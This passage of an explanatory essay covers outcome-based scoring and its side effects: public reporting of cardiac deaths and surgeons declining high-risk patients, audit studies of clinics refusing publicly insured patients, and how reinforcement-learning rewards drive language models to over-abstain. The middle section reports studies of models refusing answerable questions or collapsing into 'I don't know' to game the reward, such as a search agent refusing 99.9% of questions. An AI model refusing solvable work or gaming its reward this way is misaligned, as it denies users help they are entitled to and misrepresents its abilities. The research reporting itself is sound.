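Researchers who look only at treated patients can reach the opposite conclusion from those who follow all patients. In *State Mandated Public Reporting and Outcomes of Percutaneous Coronary Intervention*, Cavender, Joynt and colleagues (2015) analysed 1.34 million angioplasties. Patients in the reporting states had about the same predicted risk as patients elsewhere, and their odds of dying were 20% lower. Cavender and colleagues acknowledge that the register omits patients whom cardiologists declined to treat, so the lower odds may not mean that public reporting improved survival among all heart patients.

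Suppose a hospital admits 100 people with heart attacks. Sixty are good candidates for angioplasty, and 5% of them die after it. Thirty are unsuitable, and 20% of them die without it. The other ten are in shock, and 40% of them die if the hospital performs angioplasty.

| What happens to the ten shock patients | Death rate after angioplasty at this hospital | Death rate among patients left untreated | Deaths among all 100 |
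|---|---|---|---|
| They have angioplasty here | 10% | 20% | 13 |
| No angioplasty, and it would have made no difference | 5% | 25% | 13 |
| No angioplasty, and 60% die without it | 5% | 30% | 15 |
| Transfer to a better hospital, where 30% die | 5% | 20% | 12 |

As with the surgeon who saw 100 patients, the published rate is the same whatever happens to the people declined. Only the final column shows whether declining a patient avoided a futile procedure or denied a useful one. To fill it in, a researcher has to follow patients who had no procedure or went elsewhere.

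The second row also shows why the 1.30 and 0.71 in the study by Waldo and colleagues aren't enough to establish harm. Moving the sickest patients from the treated group to the untreated group makes the treated group's results look better and the untreated group's look worse, even if no patient's outcome changes. The overall figure of 1.21 is the important one, because moving patients between the groups can't affect it.

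Dranove and colleagues used the same method to analyze bypass patients alone and all heart-attack patients, including those who never had surgery. Among bypass patients, mortality within a year fell by about one percentage point after the reports began, much as earlier studies had found. In the wider group, healthier patients did no better and sicker patients did worse. Among the sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points and repeat heart attacks by about 0.5 points. Their mortality rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when New York's reports took effect, but not significantly under the other.

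Heart-attack patients suit this test because a report card can hardly affect who has a heart attack, and nearly everyone who survives the first minutes goes to hospital. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on therefore don't change which patients are counted.

The same problem affects reviews of the research. Campanella, Vukovic and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, pooled ten studies and found that public reporting was associated with 15% lower mortality. Many of the 27 studies in their wider review counted deaths only among patients who had surgery, so either better care or healthier patients would have lowered the measured mortality. Some of the improvement may well be real. Cutler and colleagues found that risk-adjusted mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points at hospitals that New York had flagged, even though these hospitals kept their high-risk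 patients and lost healthier ones.

Following all patients, including those refused, shows whether the refusals did harm overall, but not why a particular doctor refused a particular patient. A change in the scoring rule, such as New York's in 2006, comes closer to explaining those decisions.

### When shock stopped counting

New York began excluding patients in cardiogenic shock from its angioplasty reports in 2006, on a trial basis, and made the exclusion permanent in 2008. Shock remained as deadly as before and angioplasty as useful, so if doctors had been avoiding these patients to protect their scores, more of them should have received angioplasty after the change.

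Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes a study by McCabe and colleagues of 45,977 people who had a heart attack with shock between 2002 and 2012. After New York's reporting standards changed, patients there were 28% more likely than before to have angioplasty, while patients in four other states were 9% more likely. The risk of dying in hospital fell by 24% in New York and by 9% in the other states.

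Bangalore, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York*, matched shock patients in New York with similar ones in Michigan and got a less clear result.

| Share of shock patients who had angioplasty | 2002–05 | 2006–07 | 2008–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

New York's rise may not have been a response to the new rule, because the rate rose by more in Michigan, which had no public reports to change. Comparisons with New Jersey and California gave largely similar results. McCabe and colleagues studied many more patients, but one of their four comparison states was Massachusetts, which publishes its own reports. Both studies found that New York's rate was lower throughout, but their results differ on whether it caught up at all. The exclusion is therefore weaker evidence than either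 New York's own trend or the first study would suggest.

Angioplasty also cannot explain all of the fall in deaths. In the unadjusted New York figures that Zimmet gives from McCabe and colleagues, the share of shock patients who had angioplasty rose from 30.5% to 39.7%, and the share who died fell from 47.1% to 35.5%. Even if every additional angioplasty had saved someone who would otherwise have died, deaths would have fallen by only 9.2 percentage points, but they fell by 11.6. Care may have improved in other ways, or hospitals may have begun to diagnose shock in milder cases.

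The exclusion gave doctors a reason to document shock more carefully. Its definition is strict, and one way to show that a patient meets it is to measure pressures with a catheter in the right side of the heart. Bangalore and colleagues found that this test became more common among shock patients after the rule changed, although it was becoming less common among heart-attack patients in general. The new rule seems to have affected how doctors tested patients, though its effect on treatment is uncertain.

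The strict definition may also explain why New York still lagged behind. Singh and colleagues point out that reviewers can later decide that a patient's shock wasn't severe enough to qualify, in which case the death counts after all. A cardiologist deciding whether to treat the patient can't be sure how the reviewers will rule.

A second exclusion had no visible effect. In 2010, New York stopped counting some patients who were in a coma after cardiac arrest. *Management of Patients With Cardiac Arrest Complicating Myocardial Infarction in New York* (Strom, McCabe and Waldo, 2017) covers 26,379 people who had a heart attack and cardiac arrest. Patients in New York were 21% less likely than those in other states to have angioplasty before the change and 18% less likely afterwards, a shift small enough to be chance. Perhaps doctors didn't trust this exclusion either, since it covered only selected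 cases. The simpler explanation is that the reports weren't the main reason for New York's low rate among these patients. Many of them never regain consciousness, and when doctors have to decide whether to treat, nobody knows which ones will.

Excluding patients from report cards also has a drawback, because the public reports no longer show when a hospital treats those patients badly. Dranove and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both discuss the alternative of reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who had a given procedure. A hospital couldn't improve that score by withholding angioplasty from a heart-attack patient, because the patient would count either way. It could still improve its score by sending the patient to another hospital, unless any later death counted against the hospital that saw the patient first.

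### New York's shock patients since 2016

Concern about selection has continued since the early reports. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) lists the avoidance of high-risk cases among the drawbacks of publishing results, though it also reports modest improvements in some outcomes.

More recent records from New York show much less avoidance of shock patients than one might expect. *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Adi, Ramsis and colleagues, 2025) covers patients who had shock after a serious heart attack and were treated at 11 hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Doctors chose invasive management for 87% of them, and 63% had angioplasty. Of the patients managed invasively, 27% died in hospital, compared with 81% of the rest. That gap greatly overstates the procedures' benefit,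 because the patients not managed invasively were older and sicker to begin with.

Adi and colleagues also read the medical notes to find out why doctors had held back. The most common reasons were doubt about whether the patient's brain had survived (35%), the wishes of the patient or family (29%) and other medical problems (25%). They conclude that risk aversion still seems to play a part. The notes don't show this, since all of these reasons can be good grounds for declining, and the study had no comparison group from a state without reports. But the notes don't rule it out either, because a cardiologist worried about a published death rate would be unlikely to write that down, and could truthfully write that the patient's neurological state was unclear.

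## How training rewards make language models abstain too much

A league table can change which patients a surgeon accepts. Training scores affect a language model more directly, because training changes the model itself so that its answers score better. If "I don't know" scores too well, the model may decline questions it could have answered.

### Why models guess

The more familiar fault is that training rewards make models guess when they should abstain. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. Often a correct answer scores 1 and everything else, including abstaining, scores 0. Kalai and colleagues explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing is then the best policy, as it is in an exam with no penalty for mistakes.

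Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give an example of an unanswerable question that a language model may still answer. The question describes a number x precisely and asks for x² + y, but doesn't define y. When the researchers left unanswerable questions out of a small model's reinforcement learning, the model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions in their test.

### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

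Many question-answering benchmarks give no credit for abstention. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) taught a model to abstain in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, but turned abstention off before comparing the model with others on seven standard benchmarks, which score exact matches with the right answer. SimpleQA and FACTS also report accuracy on attempted questions, which favors models that decline more. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a combined measure, RA-F1, but its formula is the same as SimpleQA's harmonic mean, so a model can still raise its score by declining often.

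AbstentionBench scores the decision to abstain separately. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or answers nobody knows. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, and precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. The main score, abstention F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

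If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines everything has 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 of 67%. AbstentionBench therefore also reports accuracy on questions that have answers, where this model would score zero. But the benchmark tests whether a question has an answer, not whether the model can answer it correctly, so a model loses precision when it abstains on an obscure date it is unlikely to recall correctly.

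### How a reward becomes a threshold

Developers can discourage guessing by penalising mistakes or rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a mistake costs λ and "I don't know" earns 0, the best threshold is λ/(1 + λ), as explained earlier. But nobody gives the model this threshold. It has to emerge from trial and error, often through a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

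1. The model responds to the same question several times, often eight.
2. A grader scores each response.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely.

Suppose a model is right in 60% of its attempts, gaining 1 point for each correct answer and losing 3 for each mistake. An attempt then scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 on average, so abstentions tend to beat the group's average and become more common. If the model loses only 1 point for a mistake, an attempt scores 0.2 on average and attempts become more common.

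This process can overshoot because, as Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race*, an update based on one question also shifts the model's behaviour on others. Repeated failure on hard questions can therefore make a model less likely to attempt easy ones.

Excessive abstention is also hard to reverse. If all eight responses to a question are "I don't know", they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. In Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis, the push towards or away from answering is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the chance that the model attempts the question. When h is 1%, the push is about 25 times weaker than when h is 50%.

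A model can come to decline nearly everything without any plan to protect its score, because training makes responses that earn above-average rewards more common. Researchers call the results "lazy refusal" or "reward hacking", which makes them sound deliberate.

### A search agent that refused everything

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia repeatedly. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed amount. They began reinforcement learning directly from a general-purpose model in some runs, and in others first fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of a stronger model's searches.

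| Reward for refusing | Direct start: refused | Direct start: right | Fine-tuned first: refused | Fine-tuned first: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 49.3% | 1.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0% | – | – |
| 0.20 | 92.1% | 0% | 23.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.80 | – | – | 44.1% | 42.6% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing justifies a refusal only when the chance of success is below 5%. The same model learned to answer about half the questions when refusing earned nothing, so refusing 99.9% of them was far more than the reward justified.

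The likely reason is that refusing is much easier than searching. A model that hasn't learned to search well gets little reward for trying, and once it refuses everything, it gets no more practice at searching. The fine-tuned model could already search, so its attempts earned more reward from the start.

The fine-tuned model didn't follow the rule exactly either, and answered slightly too often. With a reward of 0.80, it should have answered only when it had at least an 80% chance of being right, but just 74.7% of its answers were right.

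Changing the mix of training questions controlled refusals no more reliably than a fixed reward did. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable and refusals earned nothing, the model refused 52.2% of test questions if reward training began without fine-tuning, but only 1.8% if it was fine-tuned first.

### Why the break-even penalty moves

If a model gets a share p of its answers right, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when the penalty for a mistake is p/(1 − p). Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school maths problems with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so its break-even penalty was about 2.3. They trained it for 100 steps with lighter and heavier penalties, then gave it 500 new problems.

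| Penalty for a mistake | Acceptance threshold | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

With the largest penalty, the model stopped answering altogether, even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training. It should have kept answering most of those and declined the harder ones, but the penalty was too heavy for its average accuracy.

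The penalty of 2.9 was also above the initial break-even point, yet the model kept answering 94% of the problems. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the 75% needed to break even, so answering began to earn more reward on average than declining. It declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved at most five times out of eight, and 1% of the rest. This is roughly what a developer would want, though it comes from a single run.

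Accuracy rose partly because the model got better at solving problems, not only because it skipped hard ones. With the lightest penalty, it hardly abstained, but its accuracy still rose to 79%. At that accuracy the break-even penalty is about 3.8, so attempting problems could now be worthwhile under a penalty that was too heavy at the start. The "race" in the title is between this improvement and the spread of abstention. With the penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% and 80% in the two runs, well short of the roughly 90% needed to break even, before the model stopped attempting problems.

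A control experiment on a logic task supports this explanation. Instead of trying, the model could make an unproved claim and earn a sure reward, as it can here by saying "I don't know." Bottman and Oblomkov compared a reward for attempts that passed a check with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random and gave the same average reward at the start. In nine pairs of runs that began below the break-even point, the model was still making attempts most of the time at the end of five of the runs with the check. All nine lottery runs collapsed to the sure reward, because the lottery didn't reward improvement.

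### Rewarding a model for predicting its own failure

Some developers train models to output a confidence with each answer. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer given with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. If 90% of such answers are right, the average loss is 0.09.

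But the model controls its answer as well as its confidence. If it answers "Unknown" with 0% confidence, the grader marks the answer wrong, as the model predicted, so the Brier loss is zero. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the Brier score alone, and its accuracy fell to almost nothing on all four datasets. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports a similar collapse into empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

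The obvious repair is to add 1 point for a right answer, but it works only if the Brier loss doesn't weigh too much. If the loss has weight k, a model that has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly earns on average

p − k × p(1 − p)

Answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns zero. When k is 1, the expected reward for trying is p², where p is the model's chance of being right, so trying is never worse than giving up. When k is 2, the expected reward is negative for any p below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 on average by trying, so it does better to give up.

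Tan and colleagues tested both weights on questions from which they had randomly removed two source documents.

| Reward | Accuracy on easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers and Brier loss, k = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers and Brier loss, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the heavier weight, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was abstaining on the questions it was least likely to get right.

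The same reward had very different effects on two sets of maths problems. On DeepMath, accuracy fell to nearly zero, even on the easy problems. On BigMath, it barely changed, even on the hard problems, where the model solved only about a third and would have earned more reward by giving up. A reward that favours giving up therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to do so. The difference between the two sets may arise because what the model learns on some problems carries over to others. It did well on BigMath's easy and medium problems, which may have kept it trying the hard ones, whereas it solved only about half of even DeepMath's easy problems.

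### A legal model that may have run out of room

A missing answer isn't always an abstention. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions using a deliberately bad scoring rule that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but not correct answers. After training, the share of its outputs on 320 test questions that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and overall accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

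Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that never committing to an answer is optimal under such a reward. But the proof assumes that adding "Answer: Yes" doesn't change the citations, jargon or length, in which case the model gets the same reward whether or not it answers. Abstaining earns a higher reward only if the responses that commit to an answer are shorter or plainer.

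Another possible explanation is that many answers were cut off. The model had to put its answer at the end of its output, and the system cut off every output at 256 tokens, the word fragments in which models write. The average output grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, because the reward favored outputs longer than the limit.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations. The few remaining answers don't separate them either. About 66% of the roughly 35 answers in the main test were right, up from 56% before training, but in a smaller test only one of five was. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would show whether it still fails to answer.

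### Penalties for refusing solvable questions

Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, the model received a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and a penalty of up to 1 for "I don't know". On an unanswerable question, it received 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly said what was missing, such as the definition of y.

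| Penalty for declining an answerable question | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined and problem correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| None | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full penalty cut needless refusals from 36.2% to 20.4%, but the model also missed more unanswerable questions. Rewarding the model for naming the problem helped less. Without that reward, it named the problem in 50.2% of unanswerable questions instead of 55.1%, but it also declined fewer answerable ones (17.2%). Most of its skill at explaining refusals came from an earlier round of fine-tuning on worked examples. When Liang and colleagues skipped that round, the model named the problem in 8.5% of unanswerable questions.

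The penalty has a drawback that these results don't measure. It applies to every question that has an answer, including those too hard for the model. Since a wrong answer isn't penalised and an honest "I don't know" loses 1 point, the model should guess. The scheme is therefore better at teaching a model to spot faulty questions than to recognise its own limits.

### Hard examples that have answers

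Over-abstention can also arise when the answerable training examples are too easy. Park and colleagues trained a system in which one part searches for documents and another either answers from them or abstains because they are insufficient. They model the second part as abstaining whenever a question's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds a cut-off. Suppose every answerable training example has a difficulty of at most 0.6. Raising the cut-off above 0.6 adds no right answers in training, but it makes the system answer more questions without enough evidence. The best cut-off in training is therefore 0.6 or lower, so in use the system will decline harder questions even if it could answer them.

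Park and colleagues addressed this by adding irrelevant documents to examples that already contained enough evidence. These examples became harder but still had answers, so abstaining on them earned no reward. When the researchers left these examples out of training, the system answered fewer of the questions it should have answered, and its average accuracy on the seven benchmarks fell by 2.6 percentage points, from 47.2%. The benchmark tests didn't allow abstention, so the drop in accuracy suggests that the system had also missed practice with messy evidence.

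### Rewards that depend on difficulty

A fixed reward for abstention is the same for a question that the model nearly always gets right and one that it nearly always gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the model's chance of success on each training question, p, and set the basic reward for refusing at

1 − p^γ

where a lower γ makes refusing less attractive. When γ is 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 on a question that the model gets right half the time, so it should answer. The two options break even at a success rate of about 25%. A second adjustment lowers the reward whenever the model refuses more questions in a batch than its estimated ability would predict.

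With γ at 0.2, the model that went straight into reinforcement learning refused 24.6% of questions and got 45.9% right, instead of refusing nearly everything. The fine-tuned model answered more questions than it did with a fixed reward of 0.20 (80.8% against 76.1%), and a slightly larger share of its answers were right (66.2% against 64.9%). Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to know less about minority cultures and less common languages, so a reward based on ability may teach them to refuse more questions about those subjects.

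*CalibraRL* (2026) also ties the reward for abstention to how well the model answers each question. Pan and colleagues estimate difficulty during training from the attempts in each group of eight responses. Their method starts with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. It then adds 1 − 2p to the reward for abstaining, where p is the share of attempts that were right. This raises the reward by 0.5 if one attempt in four was right and lowers it by 1 if all of them were.

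They add this after comparing the responses with the group's average. When they put it into the reward instead, it raised the average on hard questions, which reduced the credit for the few right answers, and accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, the method had a higher abstention F1 than the fixed reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and each result comes from a single training run. The method also can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again, because p can't be estimated from a group with no attempts.

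Starting with a lighter penalty may make such a collapse easier to prevent. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend training with a light penalty until the model is accurate enough to withstand a heavier one. On their harder logic task, models trained this way kept attempting an answer in at least 67% of the relevant cases, while models given the heavy penalty from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try this on the maths problems, where a penalty of 9.4 would require the model to be right in more than 90% of its attempts.

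## Planted cases that vary difficulty and payoff separately

A researcher who suspects that a reward is making a language model decline too often can change the reward and retrain the model. An investigator can't do this with surgeons, but can give them planted cases and vary whether the outcome will count toward their score.

Planting a single hard case reveals little about why people decline it. Suppose an investigator sends heart surgeons the file of an invented patient with a weak heart and failing kidneys, and 60% decline to operate. They may lack the skill, know a better surgeon or have no free operating time that week, or they may be protecting their death rates. If the investigator adds an easy patient and only 10% decline, that rules out a shortage of operating time, which would affect both patients. But surgeons who lack the skill and those protecting their death rates would both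 refuse the harder patient more often.

### Four versions of one patient

The investigator can separate these explanations by varying the payoff as well as the difficulty. Half the files describe an easy patient and half a hard one. Within each half, some files state that the patient belongs to a group the state leaves out of its published death rates. Each surgeon gets one of the four versions at random. Suppose these are the refusal rates:

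| | Doesn't count toward the score | Counts toward the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy patient | 8% | 10% | 2 points |
| Hard patient | 25% | 60% | 35 points |

The figure of interest is the gap between the two differences, which economists call a difference in differences:

(hard counted − hard uncounted) − (easy counted − easy uncounted)

Here the interaction between difficulty and the score is (60 − 25) − (10 − 8), or 33 percentage points. Surgeons refuse 8% of easy patients who don't count toward the score. Making the patient hard adds 17 points, and making the patient count adds 2. If these effects simply added, surgeons would refuse 27% of the hard patients who count. They actually refuse 60%, and the other 33 points come from the score's extra effect on hard cases.

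The easy patients are needed because surgeons may dislike counted cases for some ordinary reason, such as the paperwork. The next table gives invented refusal rates for three groups of surgeons who decline for different reasons.

| Main reason for refusing | Easy, uncounted | Easy, counted | Hard, uncounted | Hard, counted | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases are beyond their skill | 8% | 8% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
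| Counted cases mean more paperwork | 8% | 43% | 25% | 60% | 0 |
| Hard cases endanger the score | 8% | 10% | 25% | 60% | 33 points |

An investigator who planted only the hard counted patient would get 60% from all three groups. One who planted both hard patients but no easy ones would find a 35-point gap in both the second and third groups, and might accuse surgeons who only dislike paperwork of protecting their scores.

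A large difference in differences would show that the score strongly influences surgeons' decisions, but it wouldn't prove that the refusals were wrong or that patients were worse off. Without the score, surgeons might be overconfident, in which case the score might make them rightly cautious about operations that would fail.

The method also requires that nothing except the payoff changes between the counted and uncounted versions. Real studies have had trouble with this.

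### Bypasses and torn aortas

As mentioned earlier, Burack (1999), *Public reporting of surgical mortality*, compared high-risk bypass patients, who counted in New York's published death rates, with patients who had an ascending aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery close to the heart), who were not counted. The study used an anonymous questionnaire about real patients instead of planted cases. All 150 heart surgeons in the state received it by post in 1997, and 104 replied. They treated without an operation a higher percentage of the bypass patients than of the dissection patients, and the gap was far too large to be chance.

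This comparison fills only the two hard cells of the first table. A more serious problem is that it changes the operation along with the score, and the consequences of refusal differ greatly between the two operations. Without surgery, about one in 200 patients with this kind of dissection dies every hour for the first two days, or more than a fifth in total. A bypass patient who is refused can often continue on drugs, have an angioplasty or travel to another surgeon.

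Suppose each operation carries a 20% risk of death. If the dissection patient has a 30% chance of survival without surgery and the bypass patient has an 82% chance, a surgeon who ignores report cards should operate on the first and decline the second, because surgery would raise the first patient's chance of survival to 80% but slightly lower the second's.

Adding easy cases wouldn't fix this, because an acute dissection is never an easy case. New York later excluded cardiogenic shock from its angioplasty reports, which was a cleaner change because the illness and the procedure stayed the same.

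The survey also asked surgeons about their own refusals, and reviews report different figures. According to Burack's abstract, 62% had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting. Shahian and colleagues put the figure at 67%, a difference of only about five surgeons. Leivaditis and colleagues instead report that 66% would be less likely to operate on a high-risk bypass patient than on an equally risky dissection patient. Burack's abstract doesn't contain that percentage, and its comparison of the two groups is about which patients went without surgery, not how many surgeons were reluctant. The 62% is the safest figure because it comes from the survey's own abstract.

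All these percentages are shares of surgeons, so a surgeon who refused one patient all year counts the same as one who refused twenty. In the same survey, 70% of surgeons reported no change in their practice. If everyone answered both questions, at least 32% reported no change but also said they had refused someone. Perhaps they thought one or two refusals a year were too few to report as a change.

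Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice, with fewer than 100 cases a year, or with a mixed practice that included chest surgery. Shahian and colleagues suggest that the patients may therefore have ended up with better-qualified surgeons. But the surgeons who refused more often may also have had more to lose, since one death adds two percentage points to the death rate of a surgeon who does 50 operations and half a point to that of one who does 200. Both explanations fit the pattern, and the survey didn't follow the patients.

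Many of the surgeons misunderstood the score. 60% picked the wrong answer when asked about the statistical method behind it, and 45% picked the wrong definition of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Surgeons can respond to the score only as they understand it, so an investigator who tells them that a planted patient won't count toward it has to check that they believe this.

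### The same child with two kinds of insurance

Income is easier to vary than a score, because a caller can name a different insurer. Bisgaier and Rhodes (2011), in *Auditing Access to Specialty Care for Children with Public Insurance*, had research assistants pose as mothers and telephone 273 specialist clinics in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The same assistant called each clinic twice, a month apart, and described the same child, with private insurance in one call and Medicaid or the related public programme for children in the other.

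The children all needed prompt attention. One was a 12-year-old with a possible forearm fracture through the growth plate, and another was an 8-year-old who had had a first seizure the week before. Clinics refused 66% of the publicly insured children and 11% of the privately insured ones.

The pairs are more informative than the two averages. *Limitations in Access to Dental and Medical Specialty Care* (Rhodes and Bisgaier, 2011) gives most of the counts, and the number of clinics that refused both children can be calculated from the totals.

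| | Accepted the child with public insurance | Refused the child with public insurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted the child with private insurance** | 89 clinics | 155 clinics |
| **Refused the child with private insurance** | 5 clinics | 24 clinics |

The 24 clinics that refused both children may have been full, or may not have treated that condition. Lack of competence can't explain the 155 clinics that accepted a child with private insurance and refused the same child without it. A few of them may have filled up between the two calls, but chance could hardly produce a split of 155 to 5.

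The obvious explanation is money, since the public programmes in Illinois paid about $100 for an office visit of moderate severity and a commercial plan paid about $160. But clinics may also have expected publicly insured families to be harder to deal with. If so, the insurer's name changed both the fee and the apparent difficulty of the case.

Even the 89 clinics that accepted both children made the publicly insured child wait longer on average, 42 days compared with 20 for the privately insured child. Recording only acceptances and refusals would not have revealed this difference.

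Bisgaier and Rhodes varied the clinics' income and kept difficulty constant within each pair, and their study involved no score. They included no easy cases, so we can't tell from their results whether a low fee counts more against a hard case than against an easy one. The clinics might have refused a publicly insured child with a mild rash just as often. Refusing a child because the fee is low is still cream-skimming, even when the case is simple.

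### Offering cash after a refusal

In a related study of dentists, callers described a ten-year-old boy with a painful fracture of a permanent front tooth, which a dentist should ideally treat within 24 hours. They telephoned 41 practices enrolled in the public programme and 44 that were not.

| | Refused the boy with public insurance | Refused the boy with private insurance | Offered an appointment for cash after refusing public insurance |
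|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled practices | 31.7% | 0% | 22% |
| Practices not enrolled | 93.2% | 9.1% | 88.6% |

When a practice refused the publicly insured boy, the caller asked about paying cash. Most of the practices outside the programme then found an appointment, for an average of $90 on the day. This is a good test because only the payment changes, while the boy, the tooth, the practice and the day stay the same. A practice that can see the boy for $90 has the time and skill to see him. A client might test a barrister who claims to have a full diary in the same way, by offering a higher fee.

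Refusals by the two groups of practices should be interpreted differently. A dentist who hasn't enrolled may have no way to bill the programme, so the refusal may have little to do with this particular boy. But the dentist may have stayed out of the programme because it pays badly. It paid $235 for a crown, compared with $917 from private insurance. The enrolled practices had agreed to treat such children and still refused nearly a third of them, while accepting every privately insured one. They are not allowed to charge publicly insured patients, which may be why fewer of them offered a cash appointment. The enrolled practices that did offer one asked for more than the unenrolled practices, $124 on average.

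### Sicker callers in Toronto

Callers can vary difficulty too. In 2011 a man and a woman posing as new patients phoned 375 family doctors' offices in Toronto, one call to each. The caller claimed to be either a bank employee who had just moved to the city or someone on social assistance, and to have either diabetes and back pain or no chronic illness. Each office heard one of the four combinations, chosen at random. This crossed design gives a two-by-two table like the one for the surgeons.

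The offices offered an appointment to 23.5% of callers with chronic illnesses and 12.8% of those without, the opposite of what cream-skimming would produce. Ontario had been encouraging family doctors to accept a fixed sum per patient, adjusted for age and sex but not for illness, which gave them a reason to prefer healthy patients. The researchers considered this incentive and found no sign that it affected admissions.

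Weir (2013), in *Response to CMAJ Study Regarding Patient Access*, welcomed the result on behalf of the Ontario Medical Association and suggested that busy doctors were making room for the patients most in need. This interpretation is reasonable and matches the AMA's view that the duty to accept a patient grows with the patient's need.

But the researchers didn't know how each doctor was paid, so the study varied difficulty without recording the payoff. A doctor paid by the visit earns more from a diabetic who comes every month, while a doctor paid a fixed sum does more work for that patient without earning more. Suppose half the offices were paid by the visit and accepted 30% of ill callers and 12% of healthy ones, while the other half were paid fixed sums and accepted 17% and 14%. The overall rates would be 23.5% and 13%, almost exactly what the callers found, but the fixed payment would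 have cut the preference for ill patients from 18 points to 3. Doctors can therefore favor sick patients on average even if some practices have a strong financial incentive to turn them away.

Social status was the other factor. Offices offered an appointment to 22.6% of the bank employees and 14.3% of the callers on social assistance. The province's public insurer pays doctors the same for both, so the fee can't explain the gap. Status had an effect whether or not the caller was ill. The most likely explanation is prejudice against people on welfare, often by the receptionists who answered most of the calls. Weir replied that practices never ask about socio-economic status when deciding on an appointment, but that doesn't answer the finding, because the callers volunteered it, as scripted.

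Prejudice, like difficulty and payoff, can lead to a refusal. An investigator looking for cream-skimming has to give the easy and hard patients the same apparent background, or the effect of prejudice could be mistaken for an effect of difficulty or payoff.

Offices could also select patients without refusing them outright. Another 8.8% of the Toronto offices offered a screening visit, at which the doctor would decide whether to take the caller on, and 3.2% offered a place on a waiting list. Doctors might still have turned down the diabetics at those later stages, which the callers couldn't observe.

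### Help after a refusal in Nova Scotia

For *Does socio-economic status or having a chronic condition affect whether family physicians* (2017), Marshall, Nadeau and colleagues made similar calls to all 327 family doctors' offices in Nova Scotia. Only 9.9% of the offices, about 32, accepted the caller. Neither illness nor social status made a statistically significant difference, but with so few acceptances, the study could have detected only a large one.

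Their callers also noted whether an office that refused them offered other help, such as the name of another provider, a walk-in clinic or a telephone health service. This helps distinguish a referral from a bare refusal, which acceptance rates can't do. Offices were more likely to offer help to callers of higher status, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Marshall and colleagues point out that people of lower status may need such help more, because they have fewer contacts and resources.

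Like the Toronto callers, they varied difficulty and status but not a score. Where nine in ten offices are closed to new patients, what staff do after turning a patient away may matter more than which patients they accept.

### Emails to 6,452 schools

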